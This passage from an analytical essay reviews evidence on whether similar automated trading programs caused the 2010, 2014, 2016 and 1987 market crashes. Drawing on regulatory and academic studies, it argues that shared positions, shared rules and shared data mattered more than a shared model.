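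On normal days, δ was negative for both groups. HFTs traded in the same direction as the price for the first few seconds and reversed after about ten seconds. Market makers traded against the current price move, as a textbook market maker does. The economists then let every coefficient differ during the crash. For HFTs, only one of the added coefficients was statistically significant while the price was falling, and a joint test detected no change. The same test found a change for market makers, significant at the 1% level.

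So the group that many people blamed behaved during the fall much as it had all week. The test could have missed a change, though, because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, which is little data for so many coefficients. The economists also pooled the accounts in each group to protect confidentiality, so the equation treats the 16 HFT accounts as one trader and can't show whether they acted alike. The study doesn't report the correlation r between one HFT's errors and another's, which matters most to the argument about AI agents.

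The algorithms could do more harm than usual without changing their behaviour. Early that morning, selling 2,000 contracts would have used up less than 2% of the waiting buy orders. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for only about 1,000 contracts, so the same sales added more to the feedback gain.

The HFTs' ordinary strategy also helped to empty the order book. On the earlier days, they made about 34% of the purchases that took the cheapest waiting sell orders, but their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before the price moved up and 15% just after. Their share of sales followed much the same pattern when the price moved down. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits "stale quote sniping", in which a fast trader takes a slower trader's offer just before the slower trader can change it. This moves the price a moment sooner in a calm market, but it removes some of the last buy orders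 when sellers greatly outnumber buyers.

*High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found something similar in other crashes. High-frequency traders used up liquidity when it was most needed in the stock market, even when the exchange was rewarding them for providing it. Slower traders bought at the reduced prices instead.

### How the study's conclusion changed

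Kirilenko and colleagues released several versions of their study over seven years, and these seem to support different verdicts on high-frequency traders (HFTs). In drafts from December 2010 and May 2011, they wrote that HFTs "did not trigger the Flash Crash" but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". In the slides, Kirilenko described the HFTs' conduct that day as "Same strategy, but faster".

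In the May 2014 draft, they wrote that HFTs did not cause the crash but "contributed to it" by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. In the summary of the 2017 paper, they omitted both criticisms and reported only that the HFTs' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

The economists had already reported unchanged behaviour in their 2010 draft, so they didn't reverse that finding, but they became more careful about the behaviour's effects. In 2017 they stated that they were not drawing causal conclusions from the equation, because prices and holdings are determined together. This is the reflection problem again, since the HFTs may have caused the fall in price or reacted to it. But the published paper still records that prices fell significantly further as HFTs sold their 2,000 contracts.

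The economists' account of market makers also changed. In 2010, they suggested in one passage that market makers might have supplied less liquidity, but said in another that market makers hadn't significantly changed their strategies during the fall. They also reported that about half of the market makers closed their positions and left after the pause. By 2017, the change in market makers' behaviour was one of the economists' main results.

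The published paper therefore gives little support to the claim that HFTs panicked together. It fits better with an older theory by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, which the economists cite. In this theory, staying in the market all day costs money, so market makers commit only enough to handle ordinary imbalances. When a much larger sale arrives, the price has to fall a long way before anyone will take the rest. A crash can then happen without bad news or similarity among the traders.

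### Broken links, toxic orders and a spoofer

In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on the connections between markets. While arbitrageurs are active, buyers of SPY in effect absorb some of the selling in the E-mini. If arbitrageurs stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market, and the price there drops much faster.

Their evidence is that prices in different places diverged just before the crash. Menkveld (2017) reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that the gaps became abnormally large seconds before the fall, both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. 3M's share price on the BATS exchange, for instance, moved away from its prices elsewhere right before the plunge. Yueshen adds, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first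 to crash.

The gap later widened until traders could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than others were offering to pay for SPY. Yueshen estimates that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of its order's value, by selling in the E-mini market.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Price gaps could be an effect of the trouble as well as a cause, since fast-moving prices are harder to keep aligned. Arbitrage firms also told regulators that they kept buying the E-mini and selling SPY or shares as prices fell. By 2:45:27 the E-mini had fallen by more than 5% and SPY by more than 6%, so the link between them had not failed completely. A partial or brief failure remains plausible and would have made the E-mini's thin order book even more dangerous.

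Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. The other half were limit orders, which carry a minimum price and may wait in the order book. This contradicts the data company Nanex's claim that the fund's program never sent orders that traded immediately, which would mean it only waited for buyers instead of using up their existing offers.

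David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked instead for signs that trading had become dangerous for market makers. They measured "order-flow toxicity" by dividing trading into blocks of equal volume and comparing how much buying and selling traders initiated in each block. If sellers initiated 8,000 of the 10,000 contracts in a block and buyers initiated 2,000, the imbalance is 6,000/10,000, or 60%. They then averaged the imbalance over many recent blocks. When the average is high, market makers keep taking the other side of one-sided trading, which gives them more reason to leave.

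The three economists found abnormal toxicity in the hours before the crash, as Kirilenko and colleagues report. This is consistent with the shrinking order book and helps explain why the market was fragile by 2:30. Because the toxicity lasted for hours, it is less useful for explaining why prices collapsed at 2:41. It is also little evidence of whether the sellers used similar algorithms, because a hundred unrelated sellers would produce the same imbalance as a hundred copies of one program.

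The most famous alternative explanation involves Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In April 2015, US authorities charged him with spoofing the E-mini. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders believe there is more selling or buying than there is. The authorities alleged that Sarao made about $850,000 on the day of the crash. The CFTC alleged that, for over two hours beforehand, his program put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

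Sarao's guilt doesn't prove that he caused the crash. His orders were worth about a tenth of what the fund sold as prices fell, and the authorities also accused him of spoofing on many other days when the market didn't crash. But false sell orders could still have made the market more fragile by causing other programs to lower or withdraw their offers to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because the trading records they used contain only completed trades.

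### Different programs in a shrinking market

Of the three ways agents can fail together, a shared model has the least support. The fund's program, the HFTs, the arbitrageurs and the small investors' stop-loss orders all followed different rules. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues described the episode as an example of how "unrelated trading algorithms" in different parts of the market can set off a cascade.

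Programs within one group may have been more alike. All 16 HFT accounts held little and sold quickly, although the economists had chosen them partly for that reason. In the minutes after 2:41, the group as a whole reduced its holdings, as one would expect if many of its members reacted in the same way. But in the last 15 seconds before the pause, they traded heavily with one another. Each of those trades had one HFT buying and another selling, so they can't all have been doing the same thing at the same instant.

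More variety among the HFTs probably would not have prevented the crash either. If they had kept all the contracts they sold before the pause, the market would have had about 2,000 fewer to absorb, but long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more than long-term buyers bought. Those 2,000 might still have mattered when buy orders for only 1,050 contracts were left. A more varied group would have reduced the crash substantially only if some of its members had been willing to hold far more contracts than any HFT usually did.

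Shared information played some part. Everyone had the same bad news from Europe and could watch the same index fall. Faulty or late data also caused confusion, with some trades reported up to 90 seconds late. The CFTC and SEC staffs did not think delays were the primary factor, but they found that uncertainty about data influenced what traders did. If Sarao's orders had an important effect, it would also have been through shared information, because every program that read the order book received the same false signal.

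The evidence is strongest that the programs affected one another through the market itself. The fund's program reacted to volume, HFTs to their own holdings and recent prices, and stop-loss orders to the price. Each reaction changed something that other programs were reacting to. Kirilenko and colleagues' caution about cause and effect applies here too, so nobody can say how much of the fall these reactions caused. Still, the order of events, the emptying of the order book and the price reversal after the trading pause fit this account well.

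The strongest evidence that similar algorithms contributed to the crash comes from the shares that fell to a penny, where many firms stopped trading at about the same time. The regulators noted that many simultaneous withdrawals can cause a liquidity crisis, even though one firm's withdrawal may do little harm. But they also found that firms used "their own versions of a trading pause", based on different combinations of signals. The firms decided independently to stop, in a situation where stopping was sensible, so they would probably have withdrawn together even if they had shared no code.

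Many automated traders withdrew together in 2010, which made the fall in some shares much worse. Writers on AI go beyond the evidence when they cite the crash as a case of synchronised heuristics, in which many programs follow the same rule of thumb at once. Kirilenko and colleagues found no sudden change in high-frequency traders' behaviour and did not measure how similar any two programs were.

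The evidence better supports the modest claim by Hammond, Chan and colleagues that errors can compound across a network. But "errors" is not quite the right word, because the regulators' explanation doesn't depend on any program having malfunctioned. The fund's program sold at the rate its owner had chosen, and the trading firms' systems stopped at the limits their owners had set.

The Bank of England reportedly fears that reliance on a few foundation models could make crashes like this one more common, but evidence for that has to come from somewhere else. The 2010 crash is a good guide to the damage that follows when many traders withdraw at once. It can't show how much more often that would happen if they all used the same model, because there is no sign that the firms that withdrew in 2010 shared one.

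## Did automated traders act alike in the 2014 Treasury rally and the 2016 fall of the pound?

The trading records from 2010 could not show how closely high-frequency traders' programs resembled one another. Investigators had somewhat different evidence about two later events: the sudden rise in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014 and the fall of the pound on 7 October 2016. For the 2014 event, they could analyse individual algorithms. Many automated traders pulled back together both times, but in different ways, and in 2014 many of them were on opposite sides of the same trades. The investigators found evidence of shared positions, shared hedging rules and shared price data, but reported no sign of a shared model.

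### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. Traders measure yield changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. When the yield on a ten-year Treasury is near 2%, a drop of ten basis points raises its price by about 0.9%.

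Staff from five US agencies reported on the rally in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They had order and trade records that identified the firms, from the main electronic markets for Treasuries and Treasury futures. They compared 15 October with 16 other days, four of them volatile. Their data left out options, interest rate swaps and the trades that banks make directly with customers, and they called their findings preliminary.

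The day's only notable news came at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, when a report showed that retail sales excluding cars had fallen 0.2% in September. Economists had expected a 0.2% rise. The ten-year yield dropped 11 basis points in 25 minutes. The staff would have expected a drop of about two basis points, based on the market's reactions over the previous two years. Market depth then shrank for an hour.

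At 9:33, with no further news, the yield fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes, then rose back to 1.99% in the next five. The price of a ten-year Treasury therefore rose by about 1.4% and then lost most of that gain. Over the day the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points, but it ended only six below the previous day's close. The daily range had been wider on only three days since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

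Trading never stopped, and volume reached six to ten times its average. The price moved without large gaps, although market depth was only about a fifth of its usual level for that time of day. Nobody had to cancel trades afterwards, unlike in 2010, when the exchanges did.

The staff found no single cause. Two large orders to buy futures, worth about $300 million and $210 million, arrived in about the first minute. Orders of that size are common and usually don't move the price much, but these two used up market depth that other traders didn't fully replace. Stop-loss orders played little part, because there were few of them and they traded close to the prices that triggered them.

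### A crowded bet

Before the rally, many funds had bet that US interest rates would rise. They did this by selling Eurodollar futures, contracts whose price falls when short-term dollar interest rates rise. By the end of September these bets had reached a record. Rates then fell as investors worried about the European economy and Ebola. Funds that wanted to limit their losses had to buy the futures back, which probably pushed rates down further and added to the losses of funds that still held the bet.

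Traders in similar positions can amplify a price move in this way whatever software they use. The crowded bet may also explain why a mildly disappointing sales figure had such a large effect at 8:30. But it is a poor explanation for the 12 minutes after 9:33, because most of the buying back had happened in the previous two weeks, mainly in short-term contracts, and no type of trader changed its holdings more than modestly during the rally.

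Traders also told the agencies that some banks had sold protection against volatile markets. When volatility jumped, those banks would have had to buy bonds to hedge. The agencies' staff had little data to check this.

### Opposite strategies in the same group of firms

Principal trading firms (PTFs) trade with their own money, usually by algorithm. The label covers many of the same firms as "high-frequency trader", a term the staff avoided because they saw no clear way to decide which firms qualified. PTFs did more than half of the trading on 15 October, about the same share as on the comparison days. While prices were rising after 9:33, they did 73.5% of the trading in ten-year Treasuries.

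The ten most active of the 37 PTFs did 94% of the group's trading in ten-year Treasuries. The squares of the PTFs' market shares add up to 0.20, the same as if five equal-sized firms had done all the group's trading. For bank dealers, the trading arms of banks, the sum was 0.07, equivalent to about 14 equal-sized firms. A handful of companies could therefore determine how PTFs behaved as a group, even if no two of them used the same program. But the market was just as concentrated on the comparison days, so concentration alone can't explain what went wrong on the day of the rally.

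The staff could test whether PTFs were all doing the same thing because the records showed which firm initiated each trade and which firm's order was waiting in the book. As prices rose, PTFs initiated many more purchases than sales. Over the same minutes, PTFs also sold through orders waiting in the book. These sales nearly offset the net purchases they had initiated, so PTFs as a group ended up holding about as much as before.

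The U.S. Department of the Treasury and its partner agencies concluded that PTFs were running more than one kind of strategy. Some algorithms kept making a market throughout, while an equally significant group traded in the direction of the price. Market making alone could in principle produce both the sales and the purchases, because a market maker that keeps selling in a rising market soon owes more bonds than it wants to and may buy some back immediately. Such purchases should have reduced the risk the firms were already carrying, but the agencies checked algorithm by algorithm and found that most of the purchases increased it.

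This is the most direct evidence from the three crashes that fast traders did not all act alike. The market-making programs probably also limited the damage, and the staff credited them with helping to prevent gaps in the price. Other programs bought more as the price rose, which strengthened the feedback. These programs may have closely resembled one another, but we can't tell from the published totals whether they followed different signals or the same one.

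Even programs owned by the same firm sometimes took opposite sides of a trade, with one accepting an offer that another had posted. While prices were rising, these self-trades made up 14.9% of the volume in ten-year Treasuries and 11.5% in the futures, against 5.6% and 2.7% on the comparison days. PTFs made nearly all of them. The staff suggested that self-trades may occur because one algorithm specialises in posting offers and another in initiating trades.

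Self-trades could still have misled other traders. Between 9:33 and 9:39, self-trades in ten-year Treasuries that began with a buy order exceeded those that began with a sell order by about $160 million, close to a fifth of the total imbalance between buying and selling. Any program that tracked the imbalance would have registered strong demand, although the bonds in these self-trades never changed owners. The staff could not say whether this affected prices.

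### Two ways of pulling back

PTFs and bank dealers both took less risk as prices became volatile, but in different ways. PTFs kept the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow but offered to trade much smaller quantities. Dealers widened that gap, and for brief periods they made few or no offers to sell Treasuries.

Suppose that a principal trading firm (PTF) and a dealer each normally offer to sell $20 million of bonds just above the current price. Under stress, the PTF might offer only $2 million at that price, while the dealer still offers $20 million but at a much higher price. A buyer who wants $20 million right away can then get only $2 million near the current price and must pay the dealer's price for the rest, so the market price jumps.

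Speed probably explains much of the difference. A PTF can cancel an order as soon as its program detects signs that the price is about to move, so it can keep quoting a good price for a small amount. Dealers rely more on manual trading, so they need a wider margin for error. PTFs also have no customers to satisfy, and many have little capital to absorb losses.

PTFs accounted for most of the lost depth only because they had been supplying most of it. Dealers pulled back so far that the PTFs' share of the best-priced orders for ten-year Treasuries rose to about 80% during the price rise. The two kinds of firm limited risk in different ways, but depth still fell because both were trying to trade less at the same time. As in 2010, more variety would have helped only if it had brought in traders willing to trade large amounts against the price move.

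### A slow exchange and a wall of sellers

The futures exchange also exposed many trading programs to the same delay at once. Around 9:34, a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of orders. These orders were too far from the current price for their cancellation to move it directly, but messages reached the exchange at about 40 per millisecond, and its computer took longer to process everyone's orders. Some trading programs monitor such delays and change their behaviour when the delays grow, so the slowdown could have affected firms that had nothing else in common.

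The rally also ended just as large sell orders became visible to all traders in the futures market. Traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the rising price brought several large sell orders for 30-year Treasury futures within that range, and the price began to fall. Most of these orders never traded, because the price turned before reaching them. The staff noted the timing but did not say that the orders caused the fall. If seeing the orders did persuade many programs to stop buying, then shared information helped to end the rally.

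### Forty seconds in the pound

Banks and trading firms trade the pound directly with one another or through some 60 or 70 electronic platforms, rather than on a central exchange. They often post the same offer on several platforms and withdraw the copies once someone accepts one, so the market can look deeper than it is.

Central bank staff wrote the fullest investigation of the crash, *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. They concentrated on two venues that each normally handle 5–10% of sterling trading. Thomson Reuters Matching is a platform in the spot market, where traders exchange currencies at the current rate, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) trades sterling futures. The anonymous data limited what the staff could learn about individual firms.

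The crash came just after midnight in London, when few people trade pounds. A holiday in China made the market thinner still.

| British time | Event | Dollars per pound on Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Heavy selling begins | 1.2600 |
| 00:07:11 | Traders have exchanged about £252 million for dollars in eight seconds | 1.2494 |
| 00:07:15 | The CME pauses futures trading for ten seconds; spot spreads widen sharply | 1.24 |
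| 00:07:29 | The futures price reaches its daily lower limit of 1.2217 | |
| 00:07:34 | Orders to buy pounds run out on several platforms | 1.20 |
| 00:07:41 | The pound reaches its lowest price on Reuters | 1.1491 |
| 00:08–00:09 | The pound partly recovers | 1.20–1.22 |
| 00:09:29 | The CME halts futures trading for two minutes | |
| 00:11:57 | The CME pauses futures trading for another ten seconds | |
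| About 00:20 | Prices settle | About 1.23 |

The pound lost almost 9% in 38 seconds, and nobody has established what started the selling. Early reports blamed a *Financial Times* article about President Hollande's demand for tough Brexit negotiations, but the newspaper published it at 00:07:13, ten seconds after the selling began, and other websites had already carried his remarks that evening. The article may have added a little to the selling. The BIS staff could not rule out a mistyped order or deliberate manipulation, though they had little or no hard evidence of either.

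The pound's fall in the first few seconds looks like an ordinary response to heavy selling. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), a Bank of England staff paper, estimated how far the observed sell orders should have moved the price. It found that many small orders that added up to a large amount could account for the initial drop at such a quiet hour. A summary of the paper, *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), put the expected fall at between 1.03% and 2.87%. The pound fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds.

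Even the top of the range leaves about six percentage points of the full fall unexplained. The estimate was based on past movements in the exchange rate, so it shows the effect the selling would have had in a more or less normal market. Something must have made each sale move the price much further than usual.

### Rules that turned a fall into more selling

Banks that deal in currency options often have to sell pounds when the pound falls. Suppose a client pays a bank for the right to sell it £100 million at $1.24 per pound. The further the pound falls, the more likely the client is to use this right and the more the bank could lose. The bank protects itself by selling pounds in advance. It might have sold a total of £35 million by the time the pound falls to $1.26, £50 million by $1.24, and £65 million by $1.22. Some banks automate these sales without checking whether anyone is waiting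 to buy.

Barrier options can make the selling more abrupt. These options take effect or lapse when the exchange rate touches a set level, so the amount a bank needs to sell can jump there. Market participants thought dealers held large positions in these options that night. Banks also held stop-loss orders for clients, and some retail brokers automatically close a client's position when losses grow too large.

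BIS staff obtained figures from 12 of the banks most active in sterling, showing how much hedging and client orders would have required them to sell at each price. Between the pound's highest and lowest prices, these sales would have totalled about £3.5 billion, including sales of pounds for euros, with more coming from options hedging than from stop-loss orders. By comparison, traders exchanged just over £2 billion on Reuters and the CME between 00:05 and 00:15.

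The two totals aren't directly comparable. The £3.5 billion is what the banks might have sold, and they probably sold less, because there were few buyers and hedgers can choose to wait. Much trading also happened on other platforms. But the figures left out retail brokers, so they may understate the stop-loss selling.

The price movements give a better reason to believe that these sales mattered. The need to sell was greatest as the pound fell through $1.24, where large gaps began to open between one trade and the next, and it levelled off at about the prices where the pound stopped falling.

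Hedging rules of this kind are standard, but they don't always lead to sales. A bank that has bought such an option from a client hedges by buying pounds as they fall, and the BIS staff subtracted purchases like these from their total. The rule amplified the crash because the 12 banks together had to sell more pounds than they bought. If their positions had been more evenly balanced, their sales and purchases would have largely cancelled out.

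### When the futures exchange stopped

Many market makers in the spot market use the futures price as a guide and the futures market as a hedge. A firm that has just bought pounds can sell futures to offset the risk. If futures trading stops, the firm can't hedge there or check its price against the futures price, so it will probably bid less for more pounds or stop bidding. When the CME paused trading, firms with quite different programs lost the same source of data at the same moment.

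The timing fits this explanation, because spreads on Reuters hardly changed until 00:07:14 and widened sharply a second later, as the pause began. The pause lasted only ten seconds, but the futures price soon fell to its daily limit, below which the CME allowed no trades. When the pound reached its low of $1.1491 on Reuters, the lowest price allowed for futures was more than seven cents higher, so the futures market was open but of little use as a guide.

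Still, nobody can say how much harm this did. The CME paused trading because the price had fallen so fast, and such a fall would have made market makers cautious even without the pause. Noss and colleagues thought the unexplained part of the fall might support the view that the pause amplified it. In their later summary, they listed other reasons for the loss of liquidity, such as market makers withdrawing and night-time staff having low risk limits, and said it was difficult to know how much weight to give each.

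In a calculation that the BIS published, Bank of England staff used data from the preceding days to estimate how spreads respond to volatile prices. An extra tenth of a cent of movement within a minute widened the spread about seven times as much at night as during the day. The estimate suggests that such a violent price move would have widened spreads roughly as much as they widened in the first minute of the crash, even without a pause in futures trading. Later in the episode, spreads were wider than the estimate predicted.

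That makes it more plausible that the price limit and the longer halt did damage. But the estimate was rough, and volatility and volume together explained only a small part of the usual changes in spreads. It also took the price swings as given, so it would miss any effect the pause had on the price itself.

In 2016, most of the pound's fall came after the trading pause had started, and spot trading continued elsewhere throughout. In 2010, by contrast, the E-mini began to recover within seconds of a five-second pause.

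### Who left the market

Firms' responses varied a good deal. Some widened their spreads but kept quoting prices throughout. Others widened their spreads, then stopped quoting for two to 30 minutes when their protection systems cut in. Some stopped telephone dealing before electronic trading, and others did the reverse. Some programs restarted by themselves, while many needed a manager's approval. The BIS staff could not attribute the withdrawal to one type of firm, because large banks, PTFs and firms serving small investors all said they had withdrawn.

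Many firms were out of the market at the same time, though they were not running copies of one program that had reached one limit. Some programs judged the market partly by other firms' prices, so each departure could make them trade more cautiously. Some of the caution came from people. Staff on duty in Asia tended to have less experience with sterling and lower risk limits, and some traders worried about the legal risk of dealing at prices so far from normal.

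Evidence from another part of the currency market suggests that firms can withdraw together without much automation. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) used reports to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on sterling derivatives. Most of these derivatives were forwards, private agreements to exchange currencies later at a fixed price. People still did most of the trading in this market, yet dealers traded less than 1% of their normal volume during the 21 minutes the researchers counted as the crash.

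Dealers usually pass on the risk from client trades by trading with one another. These trades between dealers fell from 61% to 2% of the market, and the dealers who remained could hedge only about 31% of their client trades this way. It made sense for each dealer to stop once the others had, whatever method it used to set prices. The researchers found no support for the alternative explanation that better-informed clients had driven the dealers away. The dealers seem to have been better informed than their clients.

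The 1% figure probably exaggerates the withdrawal, because normal volume is averaged over hours that include London's busiest, but the crash happened at midnight. Schroeder and colleagues also found that other financial firms, including hedge funds and asset managers, "stepped in" and took part in 98% of the trading by value, up from 35%. But these firms' purchases fell from about £1 million a second to £350,000, so they had a larger share of a much smaller market. They also bought only slightly more than they sold.

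Illiquidity also spread between the two markets because dealers in each use prices in the other to set their own. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) estimated that this feedback made illiquidity in the spot market 12% worse, a modest effect compared with the size of the crash.

With so few others trading, a single firm could have a large influence. The Irish Times' *Citi trader exacerbated October sterling ‘flash crash’* reported that the UK investigation had focused on Citigroup's Tokyo desk, which sent repeated sell orders as the pound fell. The report's sources, who were bankers and officials, did not think Citigroup had started the fall. According to Gulf News' *Probe on pound flash crash focusing on Citigroup Japan, FT says*, the bank responded that it had managed the situation appropriately and that its systems and controls had worked throughout. If the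 report is right, part of the fall came from one desk's decisions rather than from a correlated failure.

### Positions, rules, data and models

The BIS staff compared the two events directly and found that they had less in common than the price charts suggest.

| | Treasuries, 2014 | Pound, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual activity at that hour | Very high | Very low |
| Speculators' bets beforehand | Mostly on higher yields, and yields fell | Mostly on a weaker pound, and the pound fell |
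| Loss of depth | Gradual | Much faster |
| Spreads | Fairly narrow | Very wide at the worst point |
| Gaps between trade prices | Very few | Large |
| Trading volume | High throughout | Fell at the worst point |
| Futures trading | No halts | Several halts |
| Recovery of liquidity | Took several days | Mostly complete by the next day |

In 2014 the shared positions belonged to funds that had bet on higher interest rates and had to buy to close those bets. In 2016 most currency speculators had correctly bet that the pound would fall, so they were under no such pressure. The shared position belonged instead to the banks, which on balance had to sell more pounds as the price fell, so looking only at speculators' bets would not have revealed the danger as it would have in 2014.

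Shared rules mattered more in 2016, when options hedging and stop-loss orders led many firms to sell at particular prices. For 2014, the staff found few stop-loss orders and had no data on options. In both markets, firms took the ordinary precaution of reducing risk when prices became volatile, though each firm had its own version of that rule.

Both groups of traders also relied on shared data. In 2014, when the ten largest PTFs traded futures near Chicago, the same group often traded Treasuries in New Jersey about five milliseconds later, barely longer than a signal takes to travel between the two. The pattern was stronger than usual on 15 October, which suggests that many programs were reacting to the same signals or to price differences between the two markets. The link between the markets kept working that day, and their prices stayed close together. In 2016, the link between futures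 and currency trading broke down when the CME halted trading. This contrast is consistent with the halts having done harm, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the two events differed in many other ways.

The evidence from 2014 suggests that automated traders used a variety of models. Even with the top and bottom 5% of principal trading firms excluded, the share of a firm's ten-year Treasury volume that came from trades it had initiated ranged from 14% to 72%. The evidence from 2016 is weaker because it comes largely from anonymous records and from what firms told officials. In both cases, investigators studied how the programs traded rather than their code, so they could have missed similarities that appeared only under stress.

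Flash crashes can happen without a shared model, at least in a simulation. *The deeds of speed* (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018) simulates a market whose traders have different strategies and speeds, and matches it to data on the pound and the dollar. Flash crashes still occurred, because the fast traders tended to trade in the direction the price was moving. The crashes became more common when the fast traders traded more often relative to the slow ones. The fast traders still had that one tendency in common, so the simulation shows that a shared habit can be enough to cause flash crashes, even among traders that differ in most other ways.

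In a list of the risks of automated trading, the U.S. Department of the Treasury and its partner agencies wrote that sudden changes in trading strategies are more dangerous to liquidity if firms react to an event in a similar way. They presented this as a future risk and did not name it as a cause of the 2014 rally.

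## Is there better evidence that similar strategies fail together?

Investigations of the 2010, 2014 and 2016 crashes found little sign that similar programs caused them. The US stock market crash of October 1987 and the losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007 are better evidence, because similarity among the traders is a leading explanation for both. Economists who measured how alike trading algorithms are over months or years found that the algorithms tend to trade alike, but that on ordinary days this does little harm and may even calm prices.

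### One selling rule in many portfolios

The Dow Jones index fell 31% in four trading days in October 1987, including 22.6% on Monday 19 October. President Reagan set up the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which collected trading records from the main exchanges and put much of the blame on portfolio insurance.

Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds and other large investors to limit their losses. It used trading to imitate a put option, which is the right to sell at a fixed price. A computer model calculated how much of the portfolio to keep in shares at each level of the market, so the investor sold as the market fell and bought back as it rose. Selling low and buying high loses money, but a member of the task force recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that these losses were supposed to be smaller than the price of buying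 the option. The banks that sold pounds to hedge their options in 2016 made similar calculations.

Under a typical model, an investor had to sell more than 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Most firms managing the insurance sold index futures instead of shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. Arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market, as in 2010.

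The fall began with news. On Wednesday 14 October, the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The insurers' sales of futures then grew each day:

| Day in October 1987 | Futures sold by portfolio insurers | Change in the Dow |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | $0.5 billion | −95 points |
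| Thursday 15 | $1.0 billion | −57 points |
| Friday 16 | $2.1 billion | −108 points |
| Monday 19 | $4.0 billion | −508 points |

These sales were large but fell far short of what the models required. Investors had insured between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, and the market had fallen about 10% by Friday evening. That implied sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict these sales, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

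On Monday, the insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares as well as the $4 billion of futures. The task force estimated that the specialists, the official market makers on the New York Stock Exchange, began the day able to buy no more than $3 billion of shares.

The selling rule gives a rough estimate of how fragile the market was. With $60 billion insured, investors had to sell about $1.2 billion for each 1% fall. If selling that much was enough to lower the market by another 1%, the feedback gain from this rule alone would have reached 1. The insurers sold more slowly than the rule required, which reduced the gain on any one day but left a backlog of sales that frightened other investors.

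Tuesday 20 October provided something close to an experiment. The futures market fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended trading. Most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Soon after 1 p.m. the futures market reopened, the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the suspension also removed cheap futures as an alternative to buying shares, and it hid an alarming gap between futures and share prices. We therefore can't tell from the rally how much of the fall the insurers had caused.

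### How much of the 1987 crash did the rule explain?

Other inquiries gave portfolio insurance less of the blame. The CFTC (1988) questioned the "cascade theory", in which insurers selling futures and arbitrageurs selling shares keep pushing prices down. It concluded that a cascade explains at most a brief and limited adjustment between the two markets, and that this adjustment results from a general change in what investors think shares are worth. The *Final Report* (1988) of an inquiry for the CME accepted that insurers had sold heavily, but argued that their sales should be kept in perspective and opposed any ban. The CME ran the market where insurers did most of their selling, so it had an interest in the inquiry's findings.

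The figures offer some support to both sides. The insurers sold just under $6 billion on Monday, about 15% of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded in New York and Chicago. But they accounted for over 40% of futures volume, excluding market makers' own trades, and they would sell at any price. They weren't the only forced sellers. A few mutual funds sold about $900 million of shares that day, mainly to repay customers withdrawing money.

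The slow recovery supports the sceptics. On Tuesday the Dow regained 102 of the 508 points it had lost on Monday, and it took about two years to return to its August 1987 peak. If forced selling had caused the whole fall, prices should have rebounded much sooner, as they did in 2010. Portfolio insurance is therefore a better explanation for the speed of the crash than for its full size.

Even so, this crash comes closer to a monoculture than any of the three later ones. The stories.finance recollection blames one firm, LOR, and its imitators for selling the same idea to too many investors. Their clients had different owners and holdings but followed much the same formula, and the falling price triggered it for all of them at once. The insurance had also encouraged pension funds to buy more shares while the market was rising, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. Each fund's plan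 was reasonable if few others had the same one. The task force called the result an "illusion of liquidity".

### Similar portfolios in August 2007

The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 used computer models to pick shares. Many of the funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares their models rated as cheap and sold short an equal value of shares rated as expensive. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market falls, such a fund loses on the shares it owns and gains about as much on those it has sold short.

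From 6 to 9 August, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week.

Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple market-neutral strategy that economists had published in 1990. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The simulated portfolio lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. Many real funds borrowed money to take larger positions. A fund using this strategy that held $4 of shares and sold $4 short for each dollar of its own money would have lost about 27% from Tuesday to Thursday.

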